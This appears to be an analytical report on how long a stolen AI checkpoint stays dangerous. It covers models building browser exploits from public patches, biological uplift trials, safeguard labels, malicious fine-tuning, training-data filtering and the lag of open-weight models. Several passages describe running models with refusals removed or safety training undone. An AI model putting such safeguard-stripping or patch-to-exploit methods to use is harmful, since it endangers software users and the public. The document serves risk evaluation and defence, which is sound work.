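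Figures on how dangerous an old checkpoint remains are hard to find. In November, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, after Mozilla had already fixed hundreds. That count doesn't show how many of the 81 an older model could have found, or how many were in new code. To find out, someone would have to run the same old checkpoint on each new version of the browser.

### How a patch can help the attacker

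A patch shows where the flaw was, so anyone can compare the software before and after, try to work out what was fixed, and attack machines that haven't been patched yet. This used to take expertise that few people had. In tests that Anthropic published in June, Mythos built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, though fewer.

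Mythos finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours, while patches typically take seven days to reach 90 per cent of the devices an organisation manages, according to SecurityWeek. Turning the exploits into a real campaign would have taken further work.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do the same at an even earlier stage, before the fixes had shipped. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users, so attackers can read a fix before anyone has it installed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026)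 adds that the model had a few simple tools, was told once at the start to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then worked without help for up to 48 hours.

The attack counted as a success if just opening a web page let the attacker copy a file from the visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 managed this against all six browser versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took around 12 hours.

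The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including the realistic offline environment and preliminary tests. A criminal would have to pay for some of that and would still have to get people to visit the page. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, but the researchers do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain overall.

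The study suggests that a stolen model remains dangerous as it ages. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tests. A thief with a closed model that old could presumably have attacked Firefox in the same way this autumn. Even though the model finished training before the fixes were written, it could have read them when they were published. Faster patching leaves the thief fewer old flaws to exploit, but each published patch also reveals a flaw he can use until users receive the fix.

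The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 found it on its own in every attempt. Mozilla's team had been searching for flaws with Anthropic's models since February, so either this flaw was new or those searches had missed something a weaker model could find. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

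How much a model's age matters here depends on how slowly the target updates. The attacker's window is the time until the fix reaches the machine, minus the time he needs to build the exploit. Suppose a current model needs one day and an old stolen one needs five:

| Time until the fix reaches the machine | Window with the current model | Window with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 days | none |
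| 7 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 60 days | 59 days | 55 days |
| Never | No end | No end |

The old model is useless for this purpose against a browser that updates within three days, but almost as good as the new one against a device that waits two months. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers were most worried about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, and recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

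### EternalBlue as a historical check

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing system of Microsoft Windows. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had reportedly used it for more than five years before Microsoft learned of the flaw. Its age made no difference in that time, because nobody was repairing anything. Then someone leaked it:

| Date | Event | Time since the patch |
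|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | – |
| 14 April 2017 | A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 days |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 days |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 days |
| August 2018 | A variant of WannaCry halts production at the chipmaker TSMC | Nearly 17 months |
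| May 2019 | The security company ESET is blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts a day to use EternalBlue | 26 months |

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. According to the security company Kaspersky, about 98 per cent of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. A patch had been available for two months, but the computers' owners had not installed it. NotPetya caused damage that the US government put at $10 billion, but it also spread using passwords it collected, so it could reach patched machines too. Some of the attempts in the 2019 count may have come from companies testing their own networks.

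EternalBlue remained useful for at least two years after the patch. The owner of a stolen model could similarly underestimate how long it will stay useful to attackers by assuming that flaws stop mattering once somebody has fixed them.

EternalBlue exploited one flaw, and installing the patch protected a computer from it for good. A stolen model can look for a different flaw in the patched computer, or study the next patch to find the flaw it fixes, so it could stay useful much longer than any exploit it builds. However, EternalBlue was a finished tool that worked on an unusually large share of the world's computers, and criminals could copy it for free. A thief with a large model still needs chips, money and some skill to get an exploit out of it, and most of the flaws he finds will affect far fewer computers.

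### A checklist for estimating the decline

1. Test the exact checkpoint with its refusals removed, good tools and as much computing as a serious thief could afford. Record the success rate, time and cost.
2. Score the search for unknown flaws, the building of exploits from published patches, and complete attacks on a network separately. They will not decline at the same pace.
3. Run the same checkpoint every three months on the current versions of important software. The fall in what it can exploit is the best direct measure of the decline. Check whether the fall is levelling off before working out a half-life.
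4. For each kind of target, find out how long patches take to reach 90 per cent of machines, and subtract the time the checkpoint needs to build an exploit.
5. List the equipment that nobody can update, and assume no decline there until its owners replace or disconnect it.
6. Count the flaws that defenders have fixed and the patches that users have installed. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute.
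7. Subtract what attackers could already do with open-weight models, and repeat the estimate whenever a stronger one appears.

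## Judging a checkpoint's biological danger now and later

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a practice network, but they can't run the equivalent test for biological weapons, because it would mean making one. They instead measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available means. Researchers also use the word for harmless gains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human ability or performance that comes from access to AI.

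### From exam questions to laboratory work

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which the model answers biology questions. A high score is weak evidence of danger, since a thief could find many of the same facts in a textbook.

Troubleshooting tests describe an experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to work out how to fix it, which normally takes experience. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions from their own areas. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

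Even so, a beginner with such a model would have to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the physical work. Researchers therefore run controlled trials that give one group a model and another only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. Some trials ask participants to answer questions or write a plan, and a few put them in a real laboratory.

### What the trials found

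Early trials found little evidence that AI models added to biological danger. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI trial with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain, which could have been chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model, but it tested models from the summer of 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

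The largest effect comes from work done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts without AI. The comparison with experts may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. However, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a more skilled user could have got more out of them.

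Trials in which people write attack plans have produced conflicting results. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, participants with the model wrote plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those of participants with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift trials had only eight to ten participants.

Researchers at Amazon and elsewhere ran a much larger study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They recruited 527 people, 139 of them for biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had no degree in the subject, and they drew up plans for an imaginary lone attacker with $7,500. Experts then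 marked the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers found no material uplift in biology or any other category except radiological weapons.

A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 per cent of the marking scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. A smaller but real gain would not have counted. The results are all opinions about plans that nobody carried out. The experts rated 19 per cent of the model-assisted biological plans as expert-level instruction, but their lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was only 2.6 per cent.

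Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding safety training and improving its content filters, and the model then passed a second test. A thief would not have the filters and might be able to undo the training, so the first result is the better guide to what a stolen copy could do.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) used another baseline. While preparing to release Beam, a new open model, Reflection tested whether it would help novices more than Kimi K3, a model people could already use. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous known virus, using only their assigned model. Reflection treated the results as one input to its judgement of Beam's biological risk, because the trial was too small to be statistically significant and included no laboratory work. The design is still useful to the owner of a closed checkpoint, because comparing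 the checkpoint with an available model comes closer to measuring marginal risk than comparing it with the internet.

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

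Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the group without models to succeed. The small number of successes doesn't settle much, and it left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner than those without models.

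Several details may explain why the models helped only modestly. They often gave wrong genetic sequences for one task, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never showed the models a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it covers only part of what a real attacker would need to do.

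These trials suggest that models in 2025 helped novices a great deal with on-screen questions and somewhat with laboratory work. They are less informative about theft, because almost all the participants were novices. A company that sells a model to millions of people has good reason to worry about novices, but anyone able to steal a closely guarded checkpoint can probably also hire a trained biologist, who can write better questions and spot mistakes. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. The novice trials become directly relevant if the thief publishes the file.

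*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out its next danger threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

### Stronger protection without proof of danger

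Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted because they could no longer show that their models were safe, which is a lower bar than showing that they were dangerous.

Anthropic ranks its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed that level but applied it as a precaution. It later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop CBRN weapons.

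ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse by customers and another against theft. The first includes programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, but a thief would run the model without them. The second has more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy out, giving the security team time to notice.

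OpenAI's equivalent is the "High" category for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* put ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code, in that category in July 2025, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also put the Thinking version of GPT-5 in the "High" category in August.

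This precaution is reasonable because a developer can relax protection that proves unnecessary but cannot recall a stolen file. It also means that neither label measures danger. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August, and the trial found no significant rise in completed work.

The first models to get these labels are now leaving the market:

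| Model | Label | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 | Retired from Anthropic's own platforms on 15 June 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High | Unclear; possibly replaced |
| GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) | High | Gone from ChatGPT since 13 February 2026; still open to software developers until 11 December |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the retirement date for Claude Opus 4, but notes that some partner companies set their own dates. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights for the long term. In 2025 it said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, and its retirement notice mentions no such change. So about 13 months after release, Opus 4 had stopped earning money on Anthropic's own platforms, but the reason for guarding it had not changed. The ASL-3 label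 alone does not show how much danger a stolen copy would add today, because that also depends on what attackers can now download.

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-5's removal from ChatGPT, and the company lists the December date for developers. ChatGPT agent is harder to trace. It fell from four million weekly paying users to under a million within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, conclude that a product called ChatGPT Work has replaced it. ChatGPT agent was a product built around a model, so its disappearance would not show what happened to the weights.

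The number of such files is growing. OpenAI first used the High category for its most advanced systems, and with GPT-5.5 Instant it applied the category to an Instant model for the first time. These everyday models will also be retired.

### Training a model to be dangerous before releasing it

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what an attacker with full control of the weights could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it to do the tasks as well as possible. They separately trained it to break into practice computer systems.

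The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's safety advisers agreed the larger model had not reached High, even when trained with OpenAI's own advanced methods. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available from other open-weight models, but on most of the tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

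The gap between gpt-oss and o3 may be small. According to Zhang's study of threat actors, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points lower than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. On troubleshooting questions, o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on where it set the threshold for High.

The owner of a closed checkpoint could run the same test, since a thief would have the same control over the file as someone who downloads gpt-oss. The result would need updating, because attackers may later have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI's decision also depended on what other open-weight models could do that summer. A developer that reuses the argument for a stronger checkpoint would have to repeat both comparisons.

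### Why biological defences take longer than patches

A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in days, but protection against a disease has to reach people, and much of it requires factories, trials and the agreement of many governments.

| Defence | What can be quick | What takes longer | When it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening: sellers of made-to-order DNA check orders for dangerous sequences | Updating the list of sequences | Getting sellers in every country to check orders and customers | Independent testers place trial orders, and nearly every seller stops them |
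| Detection, for example by testing waste water | Analysing a sample | Building a network and funding it through years without an outbreak | It finds an outbreak while isolation can still contain it |
| Vaccines | Designing a candidate | Testing it on people, then making and delivering it | Enough people have protection before the disease spreads widely |
| Stockpiles of vaccines, medicines and masks | Handing out supplies | Producing them and replacing them as they expire | They cover the threats the checkpoint could help with, and reach people in time |

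Covid-19 shows how slow even a very fast response can be. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first volunteer in an American vaccine trial received a dose in March. The United Kingdom authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, nearly 11 months after the sequence came out. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Two years later, most people in low-income countries still had not had a dose.

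AI may shorten vaccine design, but researchers would still have to wait to see how trial volunteers respond. Early access to a model therefore helps vaccine makers less than it helps software companies, which can find a flaw and release a fix within weeks.

Screening DNA orders looks more like patching, because a seller can update its software quickly. But a patched computer is safe from that flaw whatever other owners do, while one careless seller can supply customers whom all the others have refused, so 90 per cent coverage could give much less than 90 per cent protection.

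Detection can save a lot of time, though it does not prevent an attack. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days earlier means finding it when a sixteenth as many people have caught the disease.

A simple calculation helps in judging whether a defence lowers the danger from a particular checkpoint:

added harm per attempt = (chance of success with the checkpoint − chance without it) × harm if the attack succeeds

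Suppose, for illustration, that an attempted attack has a 0.3 per cent chance of success with the checkpoint and 0.2 per cent without it, and that a successful attack infects a million people. The checkpoint then adds 1,000 expected infections per attempt. If screening stops 90 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the figure falls to 100. If detection and vaccines also halve the size of an outbreak, it falls to 50.

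The result is very different if the model can help an attacker get past the defence. Suppose screening stops 90 per cent of attempts made without the checkpoint but only half of those made with it. The chance of success is then 0.02 per cent without the checkpoint and 0.15 per cent with it, and the checkpoint adds 1,300 infections, more than it did before screening existed. Screening still halves the expected harm from an attacker who has the checkpoint, but it cuts the harm from other attackers by 90 per cent, so guarding the checkpoint matters more than before. Evaluators should therefore test a defence against people using the model.

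None of the trials described above tested the same checkpoint in different years, so they cannot show how fast a checkpoint's biological danger declines. An evaluator should assume little decline until a defence is working at scale. A government's announcement of a screening rule or vaccine programme is not enough, and an expired stockpile no longer counts as a defence.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the file

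A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that is more likely than trained refusals to keep working after a theft.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, some of them on data with text about biological threats filtered out. It tested the models on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When they had to complete a text without a list of possible answers, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The filtering barely affected their general knowledge.

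The experiments also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing when a dangerous subject comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering slightly better on text completion. Filtering held up better on average against an automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards. The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which is the most relevant result for theft.

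A thief with more data, money and time might overcome that resistance by continuing the training. He could also give the model dangerous documents to read, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such information when somebody supplied it. Filtering therefore works best against a thief who doesn't have the right material or know where to find it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out whole scientific domains can build lasting protection, while filtering out narrow topics does not. They note that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was ineffective. The reason is hard to establish because developers often do not publish how much data they removed.

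Computing power is not the main obstacle to filtering training data. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering method from *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. They are less sure that the results carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. A model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. If a filter fails, the developer may find out only after a long and expensive training run.

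Filtering training data can also make a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. A developer could train a filtered model for general sale and an unfiltered one for approved laboratories, so that only the second would need the strictest biological security. But the developer would have to pay for much of the training twice. Filtering also comes too late for existing checkpoints, such as Claude Opus 4.

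## Allowing for public models of equal ability and for better use of old ones

A stolen checkpoint can keep all its dangerous abilities and still add very little danger, because attackers may be able to download an equally good model for free. This is the strongest objection to the claim that a theft creates permanent danger. In 2026, the best open-weight models have been roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability and how the gap is measured. On this view, an owner might expect a theft to stop mattering within a year, but people keep finding ways to get more out of old weights.

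### The marginal-risk argument

The objection comes from a dispute over whether developers should publish weights. Opponents pointed to the harm criminals could do with open-weight models, and supporters answered that criminals could often do the same harm without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for estimating the marginal risk of an open-weight model. It found that the research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was too weak to show how large that risk was. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

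*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Adapted to a stolen checkpoint, they are:

1. Specify who the attacker is and what he wants to do.
2. Estimate the harm he could do without the checkpoint.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much more harm he could do with the checkpoint.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the extra harm.
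6. Write down the assumptions and how uncertain the answer is.

Existing open-weight models belong in the step 2 baseline, which rises each time a developer publishes a better one. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such a baseline. They add that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm may follow, and they recommend explicit triggers for a new comparison. For a closed checkpoint, the obvious trigger is the release of a stronger open-weight model.

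The baseline also includes hosted models. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic promised all its customers models of Mythos's class within weeks. A criminal who gets around the safeguards of such a model may get better help than from an old stolen checkpoint. But he risks losing his account and leaving evidence, so a hosted model only partly replaces stolen weights.

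Defenders can also use a public model that matches a stolen one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If Papadatos is right, publishing a capable model makes the world more dangerous, but a stolen model of equal ability would still add little to what the crew could download.

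### How far behind public models are

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in general ability for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores have error margins, Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times on resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the repeats. This rule is generous, and a stricter version requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

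Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model.

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber ability, the AI Security Institute (AISI) matches an open-weight model with a closed model that did about equally well and compares their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. Barry instead uses Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

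| Ability and date | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, average for January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Cyber, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Cyber, attack on a whole network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
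| Cyber, combined index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Spatial reasoning, September 2026 | Open-weight models as a group | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The estimate of the general lag is probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag may be slightly too high, because AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models. AISI had measured a gap of six to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Barry's later figure does not show whether the gap has widened since, because he used a different test.

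A lag of only a few months can also mean a large gap in ability if the frontier has just jumped. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This gap is compatible with a lag of four to seven months, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 had arrived in April with some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

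These lags can be shorter than the time it takes for a particular checkpoint to have a public equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, came out more than eight months later, on 20 April 2026. But the lag is only five months when measured from Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released in November 2025 that scores higher than both. The difference is the time between the releases of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

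The wait for a public model to match GPT-5 also depends on how strict the comparison is. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and its error range overlaps widely with GPT-5's. If that counts as a match, the wait was under six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's general score much sooner, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

None of these figures measures biological ability, and AISI says its results don't support inferences about abilities other than cyber. The biological lag may sometimes be short, since gpt-oss came out less than four months after o3 and nearly matched it on one test of practical laboratory knowledge. The owner of a checkpoint with dangerous biological abilities should run the same tests on the checkpoint and the best current open-weight models, and repeat them when a better open-weight model appears.

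### When rivals were expected to match Mythos

In April this year Anthropic predicted that rivals would match its closed model Claude Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. In its June post on expanding Project Glasswing, it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models in six to 12 months. The earliest dates in both forecasts have now passed, the second on 2 December.

A company that has such a model need not publish its weights, so Anthropic's forecast does not give a date for a public equivalent. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security company Corridor, who thought in April that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws.

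Stamos's six months from April ended in October, when Barry published his estimate for GLM-5.3. Counting back six to seven months from 16 October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so the estimate does not settle whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos. GLM-5.3 can at least build exploits from published Firefox fixes, as Mythos could. Stamos was therefore either right or wrong by a few months at most.

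### Why an equal score may not be enough

Models with the same average score can differ widely in the one skill that matters. An open-weight model that scores 70 on nine tests and 20 on a tenth has the same average as a closed model that scores 65 on all ten. If the tenth test measures exploit-building, the open-weight model is much less useful to a thief who wants to build exploits. Progress can be uneven even within hacking. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was unclear.

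AISI's network test shows the same problem. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had looked about equal on the short tasks, but in the 32-step attack GLM-5.2 kept pace up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

A public model trained on filtered data could also match a stolen checkpoint on almost every published benchmark but still be no substitute for it in biology.

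An owner can deal with both of these problems by testing the open-weight model directly on the dangerous skill. Other replies to the objection would apply even if the tests were perfect.

The best closed model may not be on sale, since Epoch AI notes that leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If a thief takes a checkpoint three months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it seven months after release, the thief has had it for ten months by then. Published lags cannot include the first three months, because outsiders do not know when the checkpoint was made.

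Developers might also stop publishing their best weights. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because it found the model so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through hosted access, though both companies published the weights of earlier models. Open releases have continued, however, with Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights published on 4 November and those of Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. If they stopped, nobody could withdraw the models already published, so a stolen checkpoint that those models match would stay redundant, but a more capable one might never get a public equivalent.

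Having a stolen model early matters while defences are weak. This is the most convincing reply because it holds even if a public equivalent is certain to arrive on schedule. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), defenders were finding flaws faster than they could check, disclose and patch them. A thief with a copy of Mythos that month could have looked for the same flaws while most were still unpatched. Someone who downloads an equally good model a year later will face software that defenders have had a year to repair.

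AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A theft takes that time away from whoever the thief attacks. The harm can also continue after everyone else gets a similar model. For example, a group could use a stolen model in its second month to plant hidden access in a company's network, and that access would remain.

### Getting more out of old weights

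Elicitation improves a stolen model after the theft, although the analysis so far has treated the copy as fixed while public models catch up. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and further training. They compared these methods by estimating how much extra computing power in the original training would have produced the same improvement. Developers now build many such methods into a model before they sell it, so a thief who steals a checkpoint in 2026 gets those gains with the file but needs other methods to improve the model further.

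Z.ai's recent models suggest that further training may still improve old models a good deal. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 followed in August, both built from the same base. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training is the further training that a developer does after the main run. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 level with closed models from November to February, and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of mid-March to mid-April. Because the tests differ, the gain could be anywhere from about one month of frontier progress to nearly five.

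Z.ai has training data, chips and staff that a criminal group would lack, so its example is a better guide to what a state could do with stolen weights than to what a criminal group could do. A smaller group can still buy more attempts. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so $10,000 would pay for 117 runs. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per run would have about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^117), if the runs are independent and no failure alerts the victim. Better hardware also helps, and Epoch AI notes that chips can improve at running models much more than their raw computing speed suggests.

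Most of these methods also work on open-weight models, so elicitation does not automatically widen the thief's lead. Its effect on the date of a public match depends on which side gains more:

months from theft to public match = usual wait after release + months between theft and release + (gain for the stolen copy − gain for public models)

Both gains are in months of frontier progress, and the formula assumes that open-weight models keep advancing at the same pace as the frontier. Suppose the usual wait is seven months and the thief takes the checkpoint two months before release. If he gets three months' worth of improvement out of it and the public gets two out of open-weight models, those models match his copy 7 + 2 + (3 − 2) = 10 months after the theft. The last term can be negative, because thousands of programmers may build tools for a popular open-weight model, while a thief who wants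 to keep his copy secret has to work almost alone.

### Marginal risk month by month

Suppose a criminal group steals two checkpoints, A and B, on release day, when they are equally good at hacking. The figures below are invented and show how many of 100 similar companies' networks the group could enter in a given month. With either checkpoint, it can enter 20 at first. Better elicitation adds two a month until month 6, after which patches outpace the group's improvements and the number falls by one a month. With free tools, the group can enter 10 every month, because patches cancel out the improvements in those tools.

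In month 7, a developer publishes an open-weight model with the same average score as both checkpoints. The new model is as good as A at hacking and benefits as much from the group's methods. It does no better than the older free tools against the kind of network that B can enter, and neither does any later open-weight model.

| Month | Networks the group can enter with the stolen copy | Marginal risk of A | Marginal risk of B |
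|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 22 |
| 7 | 31 | 0 | 21 |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 9 | 29 | 0 | 19 |
| 10 | 28 | 0 | 18 |
| 11 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 16 |

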